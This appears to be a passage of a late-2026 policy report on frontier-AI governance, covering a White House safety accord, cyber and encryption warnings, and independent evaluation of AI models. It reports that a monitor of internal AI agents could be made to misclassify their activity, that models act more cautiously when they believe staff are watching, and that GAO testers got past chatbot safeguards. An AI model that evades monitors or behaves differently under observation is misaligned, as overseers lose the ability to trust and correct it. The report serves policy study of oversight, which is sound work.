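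The accord might still delay a law. Its text refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering giving the accord legal force. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that on 3 December the signatories agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would "aim" to hold board reviews by then.

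The first of these deadlines falls three days before the new Congress meets. This could be an attempt to show progress before Democrats take control, or a convenient end-of-year target. The dates make the accord easier to check, because legislators can ask in January which companies have hired an auditor, much as Churchill held Baldwin to a timetable for new squadrons.

The companies plan to coordinate their work through the Frontier Model Forum, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry body after signing the voluntary 2023 commitments, and it will help run the new set of voluntary pledges.

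### Did disclosed failures raise the pressure?

The failures clearly helped bring about the accord, and the British government announced new cyber measures after the same incidents. The failures may also have made companies more willing to accept outside scrutiny. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that by mid-September OpenAI was backing the FRONTIER Act and Amodei was calling for outside evaluators with "employee-like access".

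But some of this movement began earlier. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body before the September alarm, after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed one in July. In June, OpenAI's Chris Lehane had said that safety frameworks should develop "through democratic institutions" (Fortune, 2026).

The election is the best available evidence about voters. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had heavily influenced their choice of candidate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that 56 percent called the subject a "crucial or major factor". Voters also approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres.

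These figures are weak evidence of demand for safer AI models. People may oppose a data centre because it would raise their electricity bills or use local water, even if they think chatbots are harmless. If three quarters of the 56 percent were thinking mainly of data centres, only 14 percent of voters would have been voting on AI itself. The ballot measures also concern the buildings, not the models that run in them.

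An exit poll also measures opinion only once. To compare the effects of the failures and the assurances, researchers would need answers to the same question from before July, after the disclosures and after the accord. They would also need to separate people who had heard about the accord from those who had heard only about the hacking. Without such figures, the order of events supports the view that failures raised pressure on officials and companies, but not the claim that they raised it more than assurances lowered it.

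Increased pressure has not yet produced a federal safety law, and the new majority may disagree about how to write one. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming House speaker, declined to rule out a special committee on AI. Lau and colleagues note that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their own powers.

### Competition, ideology and changes of mind

If ideology and commercial interest had already settled everyone's position, assurances and failures would have made little difference. The administration's record fits this explanation best, since Trump favoured light regulation before the incidents and voluntary measures afterwards. People also interpreted the accord in line with their earlier views. Amodei, who had called for slower development, said it was only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

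Party ideology explains the rest less well. The FRONTIER Act and the American AI Security Act each have sponsors from both parties. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although the technology industry wanted fewer state rules. Voters can also change policy by replacing politicians instead of persuading them. Democrats gained six governorships in November, so some of the next demands for AI rules may come from states whose previous leaders never changed their minds.

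OpenAI appeared to be asking for stricter rules when it supported the FRONTIER Act. Denicolò's test is whether a company lobbies for the law, and by that test OpenAI was not merely trying to avoid regulation. But when OpenAI announced its support, the bill would still have stopped states from adding certain requirements. A company could support such a bill because it sincerely wants national rules or because it prefers one moderate law to many strict ones.

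OpenAI's response to the November revision offers a way to tell these motives apart, because the new version would require the company to obey any stronger state laws as well as the federal law. If OpenAI lobbies as hard for this version as for the original, avoiding state regulation was probably not its main motive. If it withdraws its support, it probably backed the original bill because that bill would have averted stricter laws.

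A weak federal law could therefore reduce pressure for stronger measures, as critics fear a voluntary pledge might. In November House Republicans hoped to pass an AI bill before Democrats took control on 3 January. It would create a federal centre to develop and test rules for the safe use of AI, with $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti described this in a headline as an attempt to lock in weak regulation (*Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*, 2026). The centre would add to preparedness, but its supporters could also cite it as a reason to do nothing more.

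### Official warnings about cyber attacks

Officials do not always reassure people about AI. In June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned company leaders that AI was changing cyber risk quickly. According to the trade magazine Professional Security, the agencies advised businesses to assume that breaches would occur. They told leaders that "it is not enough to have controls" and that they also had to be confident the controls would work in a real incident.

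The agencies warned businesses about the threat and recommended replacing old systems, fixing known flaws sooner, and testing plans for responding to an attack. Research on fear appeals suggests that warnings are more effective when they come with advice on what to do. But a business may lack the staff to follow the advice. In a survey of security professionals by the security firm CybaVerse, 68 percent worried that their organisations could not keep up with the extra repairs. CybaVerse has an interest in this result because it sells security services, but a staff shortage would limit preparedness however alarmed managers became.

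In October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said it was "likely, if not inevitable" that the country would suffer a major cyber attack like a recent one in Australia. He also told AI companies not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

The government's response was strongest where it could protect its own systems. It planned to build on two trials in which AI had helped find and fix more than 1,000 flaws across government. Professional Security (2026) also reports that ministers would lead an urgent search for weaknesses and develop ways to contain incidents involving AI agents.

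Narayan promised much less that would bind AI companies. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, objected that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". The government was still considering whether to require reports of serious incidents, and any such duty might apply only to the victims of an attack. Narayan's speech therefore shows that an official can say defences are inadequate without demanding much more from the companies creating the danger.

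A warning may also weaken the case for preparation if it makes the danger seem unavoidable. Chatham House's *Why cyber doomsday warnings do more harm than good* (2024) argued that phrases such as "cyber-Pearl Harbor" increase fear, distract people from ordinary threats such as ransomware, and help Russia look stronger than it is. Churchill had similarly complained about claims that nobody could stop the bomber.

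Chatham House gives examples of exaggerated predictions but does not measure how warnings affect preparation. It wrote before AI agents began breaking into companies on their own, but its main recommendation, to spread basic protections more widely, is close to what the Five Eyes agencies later asked for. Narayan's word "inevitable" is more open to Chatham House's criticism, although Narayan used it while announcing practical measures.

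### A warning and a reassurance on the same day

On 2 December the NSA warned that discoveries by leading AI companies, together with existing concerns about quantum computers, posed a "significant threat" to encryption that protects sensitive information. In a second statement the same day, signed with two other US government cyber offices, it said that recent AI advances did not yet pose an immediate and widespread threat, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*.

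Both statements can be true, because one concerns the size of the danger and the other its timing. A few days earlier, Anthropic had announced that its models had found a new method of attack, which nobody could yet use in practice.

Calls for better protection continued after the reassurance. That night OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other technology companies urged organisations to switch as soon as possible to post-quantum cryptography, which uses codes designed to resist quantum computers. Matthew Prince, head of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote, "Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it." He said his company had learned something important but could not yet give all the details.

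Investors reacted as if organisations would buy more protection. Shares in the cyber security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks rose by more than 13 percent in early trading the next day, according to The Korea Times' *Big Tech sounds encryption alarm as AI fuels cryptosecurity fears* (2026). Bitcoin, which depends on encryption, fell to its lowest price in two years. The government's calmer statement may have limited these movements, but it did not prevent them. On 3 December officials and the accord's signatories, who included some of the companies calling for urgent upgrades, repeated that there was no immediate and widespread threat.

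That assurance could still do harm if organisations took it as permission to wait. The NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Suppose a hospital needs four years to replace its encryption and has to keep patient records secret for ten years. A record it sends just before the old encryption is replaced must stay secret until 14 years from now. If attackers could break that encryption within that time, the hospital would have reason to start replacing it now, even though nobody can read its records today.

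## Independent testing as a check on self-reported safety

Outside evaluators could reduce the need to take developers' system cards on trust, but they currently depend on developers for access and testing time, and often for permission to publish.

### How an evaluation works

A third-party evaluation usually begins with a negotiation over which version of the model the evaluator will test, for how long, and what it may publish. The developer then provides access, typically through an interface that the evaluator's software uses to send requests to the model and record its answers. Some evaluators also get a version without the usual refusals, which shows what a user could do if the safeguards failed. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators often have limited access, information and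 time, which makes their results less rigorous.

Evaluators use different tests for different dangers. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), an American non-profit, began by testing whether a model could copy itself and spread across the internet. Its staff told TIME in 2024 that they give a model every advantage they can by finding the instructions that produce its best performance, supplying it with tools, and training it further on the skills it would need. If it still falls far short, they can be fairly confident that it would also fail in ordinary use. Other evaluators try to break a model's safeguards or watch for misbehaviour such as lying.

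The developer usually reads a draft before publication to correct mistakes and ask for the removal of confidential details. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) distinguishes evaluators who may then publish their own report from those whose findings appear only in the company's summary. A summary allows the selective disclosure that Lyon and Maxwell modelled.

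OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with GPT-6 Astra before release. Huo reports that SecureBio got four and narrowed its assessment. SecureBio disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, which states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

Evaluators may also finish testing before the product is final. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, it could not properly check the safeguards' final configuration. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's assurance that the model was safe to release.

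### Who pays and who can refuse

Developers own the models, logs and data that an evaluator needs. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that this largely lets them decide what outsiders assess, who does the assessment, who pays and what the public learns. An evaluator that rejects the developer's terms loses access to the unreleased model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Huo that companies "can almost dictate terms".

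Evaluators are funded in different ways. METR says that it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, apart from free use of the companies' models. It acknowledges that this free use and its access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. The consulting firm Accenture evaluates Anthropic while another part of its business promotes Anthropic's products. According to The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026), the two companies each plan to spend about $1 billion on expanding independent assessment. The money could train evaluators in a field that has too few, but Accenture would have a lot to lose from publishing a damaging report on its partner.

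An evaluator can show some independence by publishing bad results about a partner, since a tester protecting its partners would probably leave them out. The startup Gray Swan, which has developed safety tests with the chip company Nvidia, says it pays for its own public tests and keeps editorial control. In its tests of prompt injection, an Nvidia model did worst, with a 94.3 percent chance of compromise across 15 attacks, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*.

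An honest tester's results can still mislead if the developer chooses which ones to publish. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites Meta, which privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions differed in score only by luck, the best score would be, on average, about two standard deviations above the typical one, and a company that published only that score would make its model look better than it is.

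Some testers don't need the developer's permission. In spring 2026 investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the investigators got past each platform's safeguards in less than 12 hours. They combined the answers with outside sources and their own experience to draw up attack plans that the GAO considered largely viable. The GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that the results could not be used to compare the platforms.

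Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the audit, used it to call for legislation and said one of her committee's first hearings in the new Congress would examine AI risks. The tests gave her evidence that no system card contained, although she was clearly already worried. Covert testers can test only publicly available products, so they cannot examine unreleased models or a company's internal safeguards.

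### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on whether it matters who chooses and pays an auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants likely to pollute heavily had to send the state regulator a yearly audit by a private firm, which each plant chose and paid. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator for two years to test a different system, randomly assigning about half of 473 plants to it and leaving the rest in the old one (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

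In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. A separate team did back-checks, measuring the same pollutants again at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors in the old system reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, which suited the plants. Auditors in the new system were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied.

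The plants then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, and the worst polluters cut the most. Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully in the new one, which suggests that the auditors' incentives made the difference.

The experiment changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so it cannot show which change mattered most. The regulator could also order a plant to close, which gave managers a reason to care whether reports were honest. If the regulator had lacked that power, better auditors might have made the figures more accurate without reducing emissions.

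The table compares the new system with AI evaluation.

| Feature | Gujarat's new system | AI evaluations in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of evaluator | Random assignment | Usually the developer's choice |
| Payment | Fixed fee from a central fund | Developers, donors or the evaluator's own money |
| Checks on the evaluator | A second team repeated a random sample of measurements | Some overlap between evaluators, but no routine random checks |
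| Reward for accuracy | Extra pay in the second year | Reputation |
| Standard for a pass | Legal limits on pollution | Mostly the developer's own thresholds |
| Result of a failure | The regulator could close the plant | Usually the developer decides |

AI evaluators have some advantages over Gujarat's auditors, who reported to the regulator. Many publish their work, and those that follow AEF-1 disclose their working conditions and conflicts of interest. Several evaluators may also test the same model, so one could notice something another missed. For example, the Future of Life Institute lists a developer whose models the American and British government institutes both tested for cyber, biological and chemical dangers.

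A central fund would be fairly easy to copy, for example by charging every large developer a fee. Random assignment would be harder, because only a few dozen evaluation organisations exist and a team that understands biology may not be able to test a model's hacking ability. Back-checks would be harder still, because evaluators have no agreed way to measure whether a model would help someone build a weapon, whereas a second team can check a chimney's emissions with the same instrument as the first.

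### What developers do with the findings

In the Belfer Center's November 2026 study *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler looked for public evidence that companies act on what outsiders find. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

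They classed 211 of the findings as adverse. Each of these had to rest on empirical evidence, concern an identifiable model or developer, and describe something that could be a credible safety hazard according to developers' own safety frameworks. Of the 211, 179 also met criteria for significant risk that had been fixed in advance.

The researchers then searched for each company's response. They counted a response as adequate if it was a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and was proportionate to the risk. The company also had to have documented the mitigation publicly and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Of the 179 significant-risk findings, 154 (86 percent) had no adequate response.

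Governments did little more with the results. The study found documented policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action. Adverse findings therefore seem seldom to lead directly to a law or an order, though many may not have needed a new rule, since a company can often fix a fault in its own model.

The study's main limit is that it leaves out fixes companies made privately or without naming the evaluator. A company may keep a fix private because describing it can tell attackers where the weakness was, and a new round of training may remove a fault without anyone linking the change to a particular report. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 findings, 77 of the 179 would remain unfixed, or 43 percent. Companies also had only a few months to respond to the most recent findings.

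Casper has co-written papers that recommend giving evaluators more access, including *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, so he already had a view on the subject. The 86 percent figure is still a good measure of how seldom outsiders can confirm that a company responded, though not of how many dangers remain. A private fix protects users but gives legislators no evidence that the company can be trusted to fix the next problem.

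Casper and colleagues recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, correcting faults and verifying the corrections, modelled on oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American campaign group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone cannot change companies' behaviour, and that developers should have to fix the deficiencies testers find. Otherwise, she said, evaluation could become "a checkbox exercise".

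### When a pass reassures too much

Developers value outside tests partly because the tests reassure people. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) notes that such assessments may help to "confirm or build confidence in safety claims". That confidence is useful if it matches the evidence, but people may take a pass from an outside tester as proof of safety when the tests were too narrow to provide it.

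Evaluators are cautious about what their tests can predict. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, told Huo it was "very difficult" to make sure results apply outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, said evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems become more complex. When several AI agents work together, many more things can affect the result.

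Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, gave models the same tasks but varied who was asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when they took the person for an AI company employee. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Transluce's head, Jacob Steinhardt, told Krywko that older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer models no longer do, which makes the behaviour harder to detect.

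Sample size also limits what a clean result can show. If an evaluator gives a model 300 tasks and sees no sabotage, the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A model that handled a million similar tasks a day might then commit sabotage in 10,000 of them. This calculation assumes that the tasks resemble real use and that the model doesn't detect that it is being watched.

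Independence solves only part of the problem, because an honest evaluator can still miss flaws. If it misses half of the dangerous ones, legislators are in the same position as the towns whose officials called half of the inadequate flood walls adequate. Legislators who overestimate how many flaws the evaluator finds will be too reassured by a pass.

People have misunderstood outside tests before. METR published *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* to explain that its earlier projects with Anthropic, OpenAI and others were informal pilots. Readers who believed that METR was already supervising these companies would have been reassured by its silence, even though it had no formal role that required it to raise an alarm.

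Some critics object to the whole approach. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* argues that evaluations reverse the burden of proof, because a company may carry on until somebody shows that a particular system is dangerous. It points out that the UK's AI Security Institute says its own evaluations are not comprehensive assessments of safety. On this view, a developer should have to show that a system is safe, and tests that cannot show this should not be a reason to let the developer proceed.

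The usual reply is that a limited test is better than none if the evaluator publishes the test's limits. An evaluator that finds only half of the dangerous flaws still exposes some that a developer's own assurance might have left hidden. Conrad Stosz, head of governance at Transluce, told Huo that evaluations are among the industry's best evidence about safety. Mallen drew from them the reassuring conclusion that current models do not seem to break rules in pursuit of any very long-term goal.

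This reply is right about the value of the information, and the objection about the burden of proof is a complaint about how governments use it. Testers can show that a model is dangerous much more easily than they can show that it is safe, because one working attack is enough to show danger. Legislators could therefore give a failed test more weight as a reason to act than they give a pass as a reason to relax.

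Whether people read the published limits is less certain. The warnings published with the Global Health Security Index did not stop Britain's health secretary from taking reassurance from such rankings. SecureBio's disclosure that it had only four days with Astra is useful to a specialist, but a newspaper may report only that outside experts tested the model. No published survey experiment appears to have compared how people react to a pass from outside testers when its limits are stated and when they are not.

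### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic committed his company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with roughly the access of its own staff. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised employee-like access too. Both companies had already tried short versions. In March one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. METR found that changing one setting could cause the system to misclassify an agent's activity, making it much less likely that anyone would check that activity. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* cites this as a flaw that an outsider without knowledge of the company's systems would have struggled to find.

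The second attempt was more restricted. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, but they could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators at the middle level may publish without Anthropic's approval. Those at the lowest level, including SecureBio, carry out narrower reviews and need permission to publish. Independent evaluators therefore differ greatly in how free they are to report bad news.

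METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic may ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's design. METR can tell readers what kind of material it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a developer which reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety".

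METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an early test of the arrangement, examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. For this report Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it had described in October. It said the removed details could help other developers move faster, which may be true, and publishing them might have increased the danger. But readers had to accept the conclusions largely on METR's word, much as MPs in 1934 had to accept Baldwin's comparison without knowing the size of Britain's reserves.

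METR is more credible because it disclosed the redactions and listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers at least know how much they cannot check. A company summary would probably have given only the conclusions.

Chiodo worries that evaluators who work inside a company will go for drinks with the staff, become friends and find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The risk is real, but bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors also work on site. Some of them must wait before taking a job with an institution they have inspected, and AI evaluators could accept similar rules. Chiodo himself thinks that auditors mainly need access to people, which is hard to arrange from outside.

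### Plans for a standards body and compulsory audits

By December 2026, embedded evaluation had begun at Anthropic, but most of the wider system was still only planned. The White House accord contained a voluntary auditor clause, and in November ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, promised to permit some independent testing under an international declaration, the Paris call for AI safety and security. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google, Meta, the United States and China had not signed, and that nobody had explained how the promises would be enforced.

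Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also planned an industry standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight, then decided to build the body themselves. The body would turn their voluntary promises into detailed standards and set qualifications for auditors, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). The companies aimed to start it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and no launch appears to have been announced by early December. Meta may not support it. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, cites a report that Mark Zuckerberg advised Trump against the idea.

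The model for the new body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokers and is paid for by the securities industry. But brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. The AI body would have no government oversight, and if developers could leave whenever they liked, it would have trouble punishing one of its founders.

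Illinois has gone further by requiring audits by law under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission independent audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The yearly audits cover compliance with the law, whose requirements include publishing a safety framework. A developer with dangerous models could therefore pass an audit if it had met those requirements.

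The law also has each developer hire its own auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the experiment. Publishing the summaries may discourage the worst distortions, because outsiders can compare the summaries with later incidents. But an auditor that wants next year's contract will still have an incentive to be lenient. Illinois could reduce that incentive by assigning auditors itself or paying another firm to repeat some of their checks.

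Congress might override the Illinois rules before they take effect. Anthropic has shared a draft federal bill that would require regular reviews by evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce. The evaluators would have to report certain imminent dangers to the department within 72 hours, which is more than any voluntary pledge requires. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft would also displace some state laws on outside evaluation. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei asked Congress on 30 November to require tests by government agencies or licensed third parties but, in contrast to the draft, wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed.
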